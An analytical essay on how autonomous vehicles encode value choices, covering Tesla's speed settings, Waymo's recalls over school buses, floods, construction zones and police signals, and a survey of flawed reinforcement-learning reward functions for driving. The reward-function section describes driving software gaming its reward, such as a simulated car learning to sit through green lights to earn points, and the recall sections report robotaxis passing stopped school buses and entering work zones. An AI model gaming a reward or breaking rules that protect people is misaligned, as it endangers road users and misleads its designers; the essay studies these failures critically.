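Tesla could set that ceiling at the legal limit and require drivers to press the accelerator themselves to go faster. Owners would keep the freedom they have in any other car, but the software would no longer speed for them. Tesla has a commercial reason to resist, because it has sold FSD only by subscription since February 2026, and customers who find the car too slow can cancel.

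Tesla largely let drivers apply their own values to speed. Many drivers see little wrong with speeding, although it was involved in nearly a quarter of the crashes in the IIHS study. Software that follows their preference every time is more consistent than they are, but it encodes no better values about speeding.

Tesla's robotaxis have no owner at the wheel to take responsibility. On October 9, 2026, NHTSA began evaluating a petition alleging that these cars, about 1,000 of them, exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The petition includes three videos as evidence and reports no crashes. NHTSA has not yet decided whether to grant it.

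## Waymo's more assertive driving and its recalls

Tesla lets the owner at the wheel partly decide how far the car bends traffic rules, but a Waymo taxi has no driver, so Waymo decides for the whole fleet. In 2025 it concluded that its cars were too timid, and The Wall Street Journal reported late that year that the company was making them "confidently assertive". Wilkins recounts the Journal's interview with Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, in *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively*. Ludwick said the cars' earlier caution had caused disruption.

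Baron, in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*, reports that San Francisco officials were angry that robotaxis repeatedly blocked emergency vehicles. Timid driving can endanger other people, as it did when a Waymo stopped on US 101 in October 2025. More assertive driving might therefore be safer as well as quicker, depending on which new risks the car takes.

### Crossing the double yellow line

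Ludwick gave the example of a delivery truck stopped in the lane. On American roads, drivers aren't supposed to cross the double yellow line that separates opposing traffic, but they aren't supposed to obstruct traffic either. A driver stuck behind the truck has to break one of these rules. Most people check the oncoming lane and carefully go around, and Waymo's cars now do the same.

Software needs some way to rank the two rules in advance. Suppose the truck will stay for ten minutes, ten drivers are waiting behind the Waymo, and the weight w on a collision is 20 million seconds, as in the cyclist example. The planner should cross the line if that adds less than this risk of a collision:

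600 ÷ 20,000,000 ≈ 1 in 33,000, counting only the Waymo's delay

11 × 600 ÷ 20,000,000 ≈ 1 in 3,000, counting everyone's delay

Both limits look far too lax for something drivers do every day, so a sensible w would be much higher. But at any w, counting the queue makes the car accept eleven times the risk. Oncoming drivers bear much of that risk and gain nothing from the manoeuvre. A designer could protect them by forbidding the car to cross unless it can see the oncoming lane is clear for the whole distance, but this would cause some very long waits.

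People soon noticed bolder driving. Wilkins lists illegal U-turns, abrupt lane changes, rolling through crosswalks and running red lights. Sophia Yen watched two Waymos weave between lanes in September 2025 and compared their driving to that of an aggressive New York taxi driver. That month, police looking for drunk drivers in San Bruno, California, saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn in front of them. The Los Angeles Times' *Can driverless cars get tickets?* (2025) explains that the officers couldn't write a ticket because California allowed tickets only for an actual driver, so they contacted the company. A law that took effect in July 2026 lets police report such violations to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV).

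Wilkins also blames the new style for one Waymo hitting a dog and another driving into a police standoff, but he offers no evidence for the connection. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* calls the connection only a potential one. A growing fleet produces more sightings of odd driving even if each car drives as before, so anecdotes can't show whether the new style is responsible. Waymo could largely answer that question by publishing traffic violations per mile for each software release.

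### Staying put for a school bus

Waymo's recalls are better documented. US law requires a manufacturer to notify NHTSA of a safety defect even after repairing it, so a recall often describes a fault that no longer exists. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* covers an example from May 2025. Between 2022 and 2024, Waymo's software sometimes failed to detect chains, gates and other thin barriers, and its cars had at least seven low-speed crashes, with no injuries. This was a perception failure rather than a deliberate design choice. Waymo had updated all 1,212 cars by late December 2024.

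The school-bus recall, by contrast, involved a conflict between two aims. Drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and stay stopped, because children may be crossing. Waymo had also designed its cars not to get in the way of "priority vehicles", which include school buses. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that a car would stop for the bus, but the software would then calculate that the car might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would drive on to get out of the way.

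The rule about priority vehicles had been in the software for some time without causing this behaviour. A release dated August 20, 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, it sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way. This prediction error triggered the behaviour, but only because Waymo's priorities allowed "don't block the bus" to outrank "wait for the bus". Waymo's fix reversed that ranking.

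The recall covered 3,067 cars. Waymo counted 12 citations between September 25 and November 14, 2025, and no collisions. School districts counted more violations, though these may not all have had the same cause. The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* reports that bus cameras there recorded at least 22 violations in the school year up to December, with children visible in seven. Government Technology quotes a letter from the school district describing one case in which a student was still in the road.

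Atlanta's schools reported six cases since May 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). The August release can't have caused any that happened before it. Videos of the six show a Waymo crossing a double yellow line at least three times. Ludwick had defended this manoeuvre for getting around stopped trucks. But Waymo attributes the school-bus behaviour to its prediction software, and no source shows that the push for assertiveness contributed.

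Waymo finished installing the fix on November 17, 2025, but the violations continued. On December 19, a Waymo in Austin slowed but apparently didn't stop as an adult and a child crossed in front of it on their way to a bus. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, after finding that most of the incidents it knew of came after the fix.

That may be less bad than it sounds, because violations could have become several times rarer and still mostly have happened after the fix. The August release had been in wide use for about two months when Waymo finished replacing it, and almost a year then passed before NHTSA's notice. Waymo said in a statement quoted by Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that it had received no citations since March 2026, though schools were closed for part of that time.

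One violation after the fix had a different cause. The NTSB describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up children in Austin. The car prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo.

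The new ranking of priorities may have worked that morning, because the car waited until somebody wrongly told it that there was nothing to wait for. But Waymo let the car proceed on a single answer. The company could have required a second opinion whenever the cameras still showed what looked like a stop arm, which would have delayed an empty taxi by a few seconds.

### Deep water and traffic cones

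On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the software detected water that might be too deep to cross, and the car slowed but kept going. BGR's *Driverless Waymo Taxis Are Bugging Out In Atlanta* mentions that floodwater swept one empty Waymo into a creek. The recall covered 3,791 cars.

The perception system had largely worked here, but the car still had to decide what to do under uncertainty, and designers could easily get that decision wrong. Slowing down instead of stopping is a poor compromise when the water is deep, because a car that enters it slowly can still lose control. It can look reasonable to designers because a car that stops dead on a fast road for every puddle will get hit from behind.

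The same day, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive if fast roads were likely to flood. This was a stopgap, and NHTSA told the company to add a description of the final remedy to its report. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The April restrictions evidently hadn't prevented this in every case.

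Waymo's cars, which began carrying the public on freeways in November 2025, were having trouble there too. On April 11 and 19, 2026, six of them drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of closures and responded to them. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 cars.

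Waymo says in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, didn't recognise the construction zone, or both. The second is a perception problem, but a car that recognises the cones and still drives between them to get away from merging traffic has the wrong priorities.

A passenger's account is consistent with either. Elliot Slade told CBS that his Waymo sped up through a construction zone while lanes were merging and cars were "all over the place", and that police chased it. He and his fiancée thought they would die. Waymo gave him three free rides, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

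Waymo mentions no collisions in its filing. The remedy addressed both explanations by making the software better at recognizing construction zones and giving higher priority to avoiding them. It also made the cars slow down whenever the software detected that they might be in one. Waymo began installing the update on June 16, resumed freeway driving on June 25 and had updated every car by June 29.

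### November 2026

On October 1, Waymo's cars began driving in closed freeway lanes again. On November 5, three of them entered an active construction zone on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

On November 6, the California Highway Patrol was running a traffic break on Interstate 280, in which officers slow or hold all the traffic behind their cars while someone clears the road ahead. Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, describes a Waymo that edged towards a gap beside the patrol cars and hesitated. Officers swerved across to block it, and it eventually moved back into line. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, writes that the car "tried to blow right by", which seems a little strong if Potter's description of the video is right. But Hogan makes the good point that drivers at a traffic break have no road sign to follow, yet they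 see police cars weaving across the lanes with their lights on and work out that they should stay behind.

That same day, Waymo tightened its cars' operating limits to keep them away from freeway closures. On November 9, three more of its cars drove through coned-off lanes, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026).

On November 11, the California DMV barred Waymo from operating driverless cars on the state's freeways. It called the cars an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering active work zones, and noted that the November incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action over those in May. The order became public on November 17. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway trips everywhere else it offered them, namely Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Its taxis kept running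 on ordinary streets.

Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". Eleven in less than six weeks is a small number for a fleet that size, and nobody was hurt. But Waymo hasn't said how many freeway closures its cars handled correctly in that time, so outsiders can't compare its cars' error rate with that of human drivers, who also sometimes drive into roadworks by mistake. The DMV's stronger argument is that the episodes continued after Waymo had tried to fix the problem.

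On November 19, Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 cars, which appears to be its entire driverless fleet. One concerned the eleven closed-lane incidents. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo attributed them to "unusual circumstances" and was still working on a remedy. It isn't clear whether the cars failed to recognise the closures or prioritised something else. But Waymo had reason to foresee the situation. When it opened freeway service a year earlier, Pierre Kreitmann, one of its engineering directors, had said that construction and police activity could be different on freeways.

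The other recall concerned police hand signals. AutoSpies reports that on May 8, 2026, officers were directing traffic at a junction when one signalled a Waymo to stop, which it did. Passing traffic then hid the officer from its sensors, the junction looked clear, and the Waymo pulled forward and collided with a car that came out from behind a large obstruction. A federal crash report reproduced by Platform Aeronaut seems to describe the same collision, in Austin at 8 mph, with property damage but no reported injuries.

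A human driver who loses sight of a police officer behind a bus knows the officer is still there and the order still applies. Waymo's software apparently didn't retain the order, much as Uber's software discarded Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions each time it reclassified her. This looks more like a situation the designers hadn't fully thought through than a bad value choice. Waymo began updating its cars in mid-September and finished on November 6.

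The freeway ban and the wider suspension were still in force in late November.

### Four thousand drivers, or one driver four thousand times

Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, called an early school-bus violation an "edge case". But according to NHTSA, the fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week in late 2025, so a situation that comes up once in a million miles would come up about twice a week. If the shared software handles that situation badly, every car in the fleet could make the same mistake.

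To see what sharing changes, suppose that 4,000 human drivers each have a one-in-1,000 chance, on any given day, of driving into a closed lane. They make their mistakes independently. The expected number of incidents is

4,000 × 1/1,000 = 4 a day

The count varies by about √4 = 2 from day to day, and it exceeds ten on only about one day in 350.

Now suppose 4,000 cars run the same software. On 999 days out of 1,000 it handles every closure perfectly. On the remaining day, something appears that it can't handle, perhaps a new type of barrier, and every car drives into a closed lane. The expected number is the same:

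1/1,000 × 4,000 = 4 a day

But the incidents all happen at once, and a city's police force that can handle four stray cars a day more or less indefinitely can't handle 4,000 in one afternoon.

Real fleets fall somewhere in between, because a car can make the mistake only if it meets the barrier. Waymo's construction-zone incidents were clustered, with one on April 11, five on April 19 and seven on May 18. If 13 independent mistakes had fallen at random over those 38 days, the chance of seven or more landing on the same day would have been about one in two million. Waymo kept its cars off freeways for part of that time, which makes the chance higher but still very small. Human drivers' mistakes aren't perfectly independent either, since one badly marked ramp can fool many people in an evening. Unlike human drivers, though, Waymos that have never seen that ramp all share the same blind spot.

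Clustering also makes a clean record less reassuring. In a year, the 4,000 human drivers would have about 1,460 incidents, so nobody could miss the problem. The shared software would get through the whole year without a single incident with probability

0.999³⁶⁵ ≈ 0.69

A regulator who looked at that year's data would probably conclude that the software was flawless. Waymo's crash record is very good, but its statistical margins are calculated on the assumption that crashes happen independently, and they don't reflect a fault that has not yet been triggered. The rule about not blocking school buses was a fault of that kind until September 2025.

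### One update, every car

Sharing software has an equally large advantage. If 4,000 people misunderstand the law on school buses, somebody has to teach all 4,000, many will forget, and new drivers will make the same mistake next year. Waymo can correct its whole fleet with one fix, which lasts unless a later release undoes it. The size of the advantage depends on how quickly the company finds the fault and whether the fix works.

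| Fault | First known incident | Remedy in every car | Time taken | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates and chains | 2022 | Late December 2024 | Two to three years | NHTSA closed its investigation |
| School buses | September 22, 2025 | November 17, 2025 | 56 days | More violations; NHTSA is reviewing the fix |
| Flooded roads | April 4, 2026 | Restrictions only, April 20, 2026 | 16 days | Cars entered floods again in May |
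| Construction zones | April 11, 2026 | June 29, 2026 | 79 days | Cars entered closed lanes again from October |
| Police hand signals | May 8, 2026 | November 6, 2026 | 182 days | Too early to tell |
| Closed freeway lanes | October 2026 | None by late November | Unfinished | Freeway driving suspended |

Waymo's filing on flooded roads starts with an April 20 incident and describes restrictions imposed the same day. But Traffic Technology Today reports that another empty Waymo had to be pulled out of high water on April 4. If that car made the same mistake, Waymo took 16 days to respond.

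Installing an update usually takes less time than the work that precedes it. Waymo installed the school-bus fix in 12 days and the construction-zone fix in 13, after spending weeks noticing a pattern, finding the cause and testing a solution. Apart from gates and chains, the hand-signal fault has the longest time in the table, although it was the only later fault that Waymo linked to a collision. Waymo may have judged the fault rare, or hard to fix without making the cars freeze at every junction where someone is waving.

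The quickest remedy is to restrict where the cars drive, which doesn't require new software. Waymo can tell every car to stay off flood-prone roads, or off all freeways, within hours, and no government could do that with human drivers. Restrictions cost the company money and make passengers' trips longer, so deciding when to impose or lift one is a value choice. In June, Waymo judged its construction-zone fix good enough to let the cars back on freeways. The incidents that began in October suggest that it judged wrongly, or that it had fixed only part of the problem.

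Three of the remedies in the table fell short at the first attempt, and Waymo made several attempts at the one for freeways. Updates can also introduce faults, as the one that caused the school-bus behaviour did. Releasing an update to every car at once would spread any new mistake across the fleet, which is a good reason to install it gradually, as Waymo did with its school-bus fix, even though some cars then keep the old fault for longer.

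Outsiders found many of the failures. Waymo's own monitoring caught the first known school-bus incident, but cameras on the buses recorded the violations that continued after the fix, and a passenger's video brought the traffic break to wide public attention. After the voluntary pause in May, Waymo itself judged its cars ready and returned them to freeways in just over five weeks. In California, the DMV will now decide whether the cars are ready, and Waymo must show it evidence that they can recognise construction zones and emergency vehicles and respond to them properly.

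## Published reward functions and the crashes they would accept

In its recall filings, Waymo says that its software gave one aim too much priority over another. It doesn't give the weights, so outsiders can't check whether the numbers matched what it intended. Academic researchers who train driving software, mostly in simulators, often publish their numbers. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 such papers and examined nine of the reward functions in detail. Under seven of the nine, a drive that ends in a crash would score higher than leaving the car parked, which the designers presumably didn't intend.

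### How a formula becomes a way of driving

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software drives, the reward function gives it points at every step (often ten times a second), and training shifts its policy towards whatever earned more points. Researchers call the total for one drive the return, or G. If the reward function gives a bad drive more points than a good one, more effective training will make the software drive worse. A conventional planner's cost function can contain the same mistakes.

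Knox and colleagues, who worked at Bosch, the University of Texas at Austin and Sony AI, collected every paper on reinforcement learning for driving that they could find in the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, plus some from specialist driving venues. They chose ten for closer study, arbitrarily by their own account, and wrote to the researchers behind them for missing details. They then applied eight checks:

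| Check | What it looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Points for a driving habit instead of an outcome | 13 of 19 papers used such points |
| Preference order | Drives that the formula ranks differently from people | 7 of 9 preferred a crash to staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | The crash rate at which driving and parking score the same | 9 of 9 would accept more crashes than a drunk teenager has |
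| Loopholes | Bad behaviour that earns points | One example, not catastrophic |
| Missing outcomes | Something people care about that earns or costs nothing | No count |
| Redundant outcomes | One outcome that counts twice | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | Numbers adjusted until the car drove acceptably | 8 of 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | Details missing from the published paper | 9 of 10 |

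Failing any of the first four means that the formula has a fault. The other four are warning signs.

### A crash halfway, or no trip at all

The preference check compares two drives. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would choose the second. (One of the ten papers used a simulation in which collisions seemed to be impossible, which is why the count is out of nine.)

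Liang and colleagues' 2018 formula for a system called CIRL gives one point for each km/h of speed, ten times a second, and deducts 100 points for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian. At 60 km/h the car gains 600 points a second, so a sixth of a second of driving offsets the penalty for hitting a pedestrian. Knox and colleagues estimate that a one-kilometre trip that ends in a crash halfway scores 16,900, so the formula wrongly ranks it above staying parked, which scores 0.

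A crash also ends the drive, and the car loses the points it would have earned on the rest of the route. The full kilometre would have earned 36,000 points, so software trained on this formula will still tend to avoid crashing. But the car has fewer points left to lose as it nears its destination, although hitting a pedestrian there is just as bad.

Some of these projects never gave the car the option of staying parked, and one simulated a road with a minimum speed of 40 km/h. The test is arguably unfair to them, since a formula may produce a silly result in a situation its designers never needed it to handle. But a car at a junction faces a smaller version of the same choice whenever it can either wait or pull into a tight gap, and the same points determine what it does.

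### One crash in how many kilometres?

Ranking a guaranteed crash below parking is a very weak test, since real driving involves small chances of a crash. The risk-tolerance check finds the crash rate at which a formula scores driving and parking equally, called the indifference point.

Take an illustrative formula that gives 1 point per kilometre, deducts 50 for a collision and gives 0 for staying parked. If the car crashes c times per kilometre, then

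average reward per kilometre = 1 − 50c

This is zero when c = 1/50. Driving beats parking unless the car crashes more often than once in 50 km. Yet on a 10 km trip the formula passes the halfway test easily, because a crash after 5 km scores 5 − 50 = −45. (On a 200 km trip it fails, with 100 − 50 = +50.)

Human drivers have about 4 police-reportable crashes per million miles, or one in roughly 400,000 km. For driving at that rate to score no better than parking, the penalty has to satisfy

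1 − penalty ÷ 400,000 = 0

so it must be about 400,000 points, which is 8,000 times larger than 50.

Knox and colleagues do the same calculation for whole trips. They look for the probability of success, p, at which setting off is worth exactly as much as staying put:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Isele and colleagues' 2018 formula, for crossing or turning at junctions, gives 1 point for getting through, deducts 10 for a collision and takes off 0.01 for every fifth of a second. A successful turn scores about 0.8, a crash halfway −10.1, and waiting until the 20-second limit runs out −1. So

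p = (10.1 − 1) ÷ (10.1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.835

That is about five successful turns for every crash. Each turn covers about 20 metres, so the formula would favour driving even if the car crashed about every 110 metres. This is one of the two formulas that passed the halfway test.

The other came from Cai and colleagues' LeTS-Drive (2019), which deducts at least 500 points for hitting a pedestrian or an obstacle, and more at higher speeds. It was the strictest of the nine, and it breaks even at about one crash per kilometre. (The published working gives −515.71 as the score for a crash, which looks like a slip. A score of about −2,342 reproduces the published result.)

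For comparison, Knox and colleagues took the police-reported crash rate of American drivers aged 16 and 17, the highest of any age group, and multiplied it by 37 to estimate the rate for drunk drivers of that age. LeTS-Drive's formula would still rate a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as those drunk drivers as acceptable. Real-world standards apply to all but one of the nine formulas, which came from a racing game.

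They chose teenagers because American law lets 16-year-olds drive but bans drunk driving, so the risk that society tolerates probably lies somewhere between the two groups' crash rates. By that reasoning, 400,000 is a demanding penalty. Society licenses people who crash much more often than average, and most average drivers think their trips are worth the risk. A designer could defend a smaller penalty, but 50 would be hard to defend.

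Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, which would at least put the trade-offs in a familiar unit. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020. On that scale, the weight w of 20 million seconds in the cyclist example looks far too low. Assuming a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, 20 million seconds is worth about $110,000. If one in ten such collisions killed the cyclist, the deaths alone would cost an average of $1.16 million per collision.

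### Points for good habits

Software that earns points only on arrival gets little guidance during a long drive. Designers therefore add points for habits that usually go with good driving, a practice known as reward shaping. Among the 13 papers that used reward shaping, some penalised straying from the centre of the lane, changing lanes or entering the opposite lane, and one penalised having the turn signal on.

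Such habits aren't always good. A penalty for entering the opposite lane discourages the car from giving a cyclist enough room on a narrow road. A penalty for changing lanes discourages it from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Real outcomes can conflict too, since rewarding fuel savings may discourage a burst of acceleration that would avoid a crash. But if the designer has weighted fuel and crashes correctly, giving up some of one for the other is a real improvement, whereas keeping the car centred in its lane benefits nobody in itself.

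There is a safe way to give hints. The designer assigns a score Φ to each situation and pays the car only the *change* in that score. If later points count as much as earlier ones, nearly everything cancels over a whole drive:

(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + … + (Φ_T − Φ_{T−1}) = Φ_T − Φ₀

If every drive starts in the same place and the designer gives the same Φ to every possible ending, then every drive collects the same total bonus, and the hints can't change which drive ranks highest. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely, eight used shaping, and none of those eight separated the hints from the real goals or offered this kind of guarantee.

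Careless hints in a reward function create loopholes. In the classic case, a vehicle earns points for moving forward and loses none for going back, so it learns to drive in circles. Knox and colleagues found nothing that dramatic in the driving papers. Their example is Jaritz and colleagues' racing car, which missed the fastest line because its reward function rewarded it for keeping to the middle of the track.

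*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) reports a loophole in Roach, a popular reward function. Roach gives points at every moment for matching a desired speed, which is zero at a red light, so a car standing at a red light earns full points. Lights in the CARLA simulator stay red for a long time and turn green briefly, and the software sometimes learned to sit through the green and wait for the next red. In many training runs the software eventually stopped doing this, but the finished version still slowed down as it approached green lights, presumably because arriving on red earned more points.

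### Adjusting the numbers until the car behaves

Eight of the teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward functions. All eight had written one, trained a car with it, watched how the car drove, and changed the weights or terms until they were satisfied.

This is a natural way to get a car moving, but the final crash penalty then reflects what helped one algorithm learn in one simulator, not anybody's judgement of how bad a crash is. The two can differ enormously, because untrained software crashes all the time. If each crash deducts 400,000 points, the software may quickly learn that the best policy is not to move. *DriveMind* (2025) notes that staying still is often the best strategy under a formula that penalises collisions and rewards nothing.

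Knox and colleagues accept that a small penalty can help at the start. They propose raising it as the driving improves, until it reaches the value the designer believes is right. They also think it reasonable to revise a formula when the car's behaviour shows designers that they misunderstood their own goal.

That can happen even to careful people. When Knox and colleagues tried to write a reward term for progress, they began with the share of the route completed. They then compared two taxi services. One always drops its passengers exactly halfway, and the other completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Both average 50% progress, but Knox and colleagues would much prefer the one that cancels.

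### Research papers and real cars

The ten papers, published from 2017 to 2020, were experiments in getting software to learn at all, and none describes the software in a commercial robotaxi. Knox and colleagues say they don't mean to condemn the work and consider much of it excellent. They calculated their scores using assumed speeds and trip lengths where the papers gave none, but gaps this large should remain under different assumptions.

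An indifference point is the highest crash rate acceptable under a formula, not a forecast, and software may drive much more safely than that. Judging by Waymo's crash record, its whole system of rules, training and tests clearly doesn't produce a crash every kilometre, whatever numbers it uses. The survey does show that competent engineers can write down a value they don't hold and publish it without anyone noticing.

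### What has improved since

Some newer formulas stick to outcomes. Jaeger and colleagues replaced Roach's many terms with

reward = share of route completed × penalty factors − T

where the share is a percentage, the factors fall below 1 for lesser faults such as speeding, and T is 1 for a collision or for running a red light, either of which also ends the drive. A car can earn only 100 points in total, so it gains nothing by waiting at lights.

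In simulation, software trained this way scored 64 on a benchmark where Roach scored 22, and collisions with other vehicles fell from 2.42 to 0.36 on the benchmark's measure. Much of the gain came from extra training, which the simpler formula made possible. With the same amount of data, the new formula scored 38 and the old one 34.

This formula still fails the halfway test, because a crash halfway scores about 50 − 1 = 49 and a parked car scores 0. Jaeger and colleagues kept T small so that the software wouldn't learn to stay parked. A formula that fails the test can still produce much safer driving than its predecessor, because a car that crashes can't earn points for the rest of the route. But it would be a poor guide to whether the car should go out in a snowstorm.

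*Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) still penalises distance from the centre of the lane. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, report that even experts commonly design reward functions by trial and error.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) offers a better way to check formulas. It measures how closely a formula's ranking of drives matches a person's, from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. In a study, 11 practitioners were 41% more successful at picking formulas that trained well when they used the measure, though the task was a simple test problem and not driving.

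The measure counts disagreements but ignores how serious each one is. In Muslimani and colleagues' toy driving example, a safe trip scores 10, parking 0 and a crash −50. A gamble with a 10% chance of crashing averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which beats parking. Suppose a person ranks the four options the same way, except that she prefers parking to the gamble. Five of the six pairs agree and one disagrees, so the measure is (5 − 1) ÷ 6 ≈ 0.67. That seems fairly high, given that a car following the formula would take a 10% chance of crashing rather than stay parked.

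### Learning the numbers from people

Designers can also avoid choosing the numbers themselves by asking people which of two drives they prefer and fitting a formula to the answers. *DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows why designers might want to do this by examining a widely used scoring formula, which multiplies its terms for collisions and traffic lights by an average of its terms for progress, comfort and lane-keeping. A collision can bring the whole score to zero, so the formula should rank parking above crashing.

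The formula does worse on finer judgements. A car fails the lane-keeping term if it spends more than two seconds over half a metre from the centre of its lane, even if it is leaving room for somebody. On 1,166 pairs of drives, the formula ranked the pair the same way as a human judge only 41% of the time, which is worse than chance. An AI model trained on such comparisons matched the judge 76% of the time. Song and colleagues had deliberately picked scenes where the formula seemed to go wrong, so 41% isn't its usual rate, and the only human judge was the paper's main author. Still, such errors can carry over into driving systems, because developers use the scores for training as well as testing. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes one system that learns its reward from this formula's scores.

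*The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) proposes applying the method to ethics directly, with people choosing the more ethically appropriate of two drives. Like much work of this kind, it assumes that

probability of preferring A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(G_A − G_B))

where G_A and G_B are the learned scores of the two drives. Only the difference between the scores matters, and the probability soon gets very close to 1. If a crash scores 50 points below a safe drive, the formula predicts that people will practically always choose the safe drive. If it scores 400,000 points below, the prediction is the same. People who reject every crash they see therefore give the software almost no information about which penalty is right. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges a related gap, that comparisons fix the order of drives but not the reward at each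 step, and it collects people's reasons as well as their choices.

To set the crash penalty, designers would have to ask people about risks. Shi and Knox's method could do this because it generates hypothetical pairs, and each answer rules out about half of the remaining possible weights. If the penalty lies between 0 and 1 million, ten answers narrow it to a band about 1,000 wide. But the method relies on consistent answers, and few people can say whether one crash in 300,000 km is acceptable and one in 200,000 km is not.

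Designers can also choose the wrong things to measure before they set any weights. In one illustration, Shi and Knox translate the goal of minimising collisions into measurements of peak acceleration and jerk. A car that brakes hard to avoid a child scores badly on both. Uber limited jerk in its test cars, which weakened their emergency braking.

So designers may sincerely put safety first and still write a formula that gives it too little weight. The four-step argument for AVs depends on software applying its designers' choice every time, but the software applies the formula, and somebody has to check that the formula matches the choice. The indifference test is an easy way to start, since it takes a few lines of arithmetic and no access to the car. A regulator could ask a company that uses this kind of formula for the crash rate at which driving and parking score the same.

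## A planner that divides risk between road users

A crash penalty can be the right size and still not depend on who gets hurt. The CIRL formula deducts the same 100 points for hitting a vehicle as for hitting a pedestrian. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022), written at the Technical University of Munich and published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023, describes a planner that estimates the danger to each person separately and weighs different ways of dividing it. In one set of simulations, this planner caused less than half as much harm to pedestrians and cyclists as one that protected only its own car. Some of the harm they avoided fell on people in other vehicles instead.

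### Between a truck and a cyclist

Geisslinger's doctoral thesis, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), describes a car driving between a truck on its left and a cyclist on its right. Moving left puts the car's passengers in more danger from the truck, while moving right puts the cyclist in more danger from the car. This is routine driving, and nearly every such drive ends safely wherever the car positions itself. But the software has to choose a position, and a fleet will repeat that choice millions of times.

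The trolley problem is a thought experiment that asks whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, whom Geisslinger and colleagues cite, call the everyday version on the road a statistical trolley dilemma. The position a designer chooses for the car affects how many cyclists and how many passengers get hurt over the years, even though the designer never picks a particular victim.

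The Munich planner handles this by calculating a risk for each person:

risk = probability of a collision × estimated harm

Harm runs from 0 (no injury) to 1 (the worst possible injury). It depends mainly on how abruptly a collision would change a person's speed, which for road user A hitting road user B is

change in A's speed = closing speed × B's mass ÷ (A's mass + B's mass)

Suppose a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist at a relative speed of 35 km/h, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kg. The collision changes the cyclist's speed by 33 km/h and the car's by only 2 km/h. If a 15-tonne truck hits the car at the same relative speed, the car's speed changes by 32 km/h and the truck's by 3 km/h. A formula fitted to American crash data then converts the change in speed into a probability of serious injury. It uses one set of curves for people inside vehicles and another for pedestrians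 and cyclists, who have no bodywork to protect them. It leaves out age, sex and other personal traits, which the law in many countries also forbids using.

An invented example shows how much depends on the rule for dividing risk. In it, a collision with the car causes the cyclist harm of 0.8, and a collision with the truck causes the car's passenger harm of 0.4. The example leaves out the truck driver because he is barely at risk. All figures are per million passes.

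| Car's position | Collisions with cyclist | Cyclist's risk | Collisions with truck | Passenger's risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the cyclist | 8 | 6.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 6.8 |
| In the middle | 5 | 4.0 | 10 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| Near the truck | 0 | 0 | 25 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

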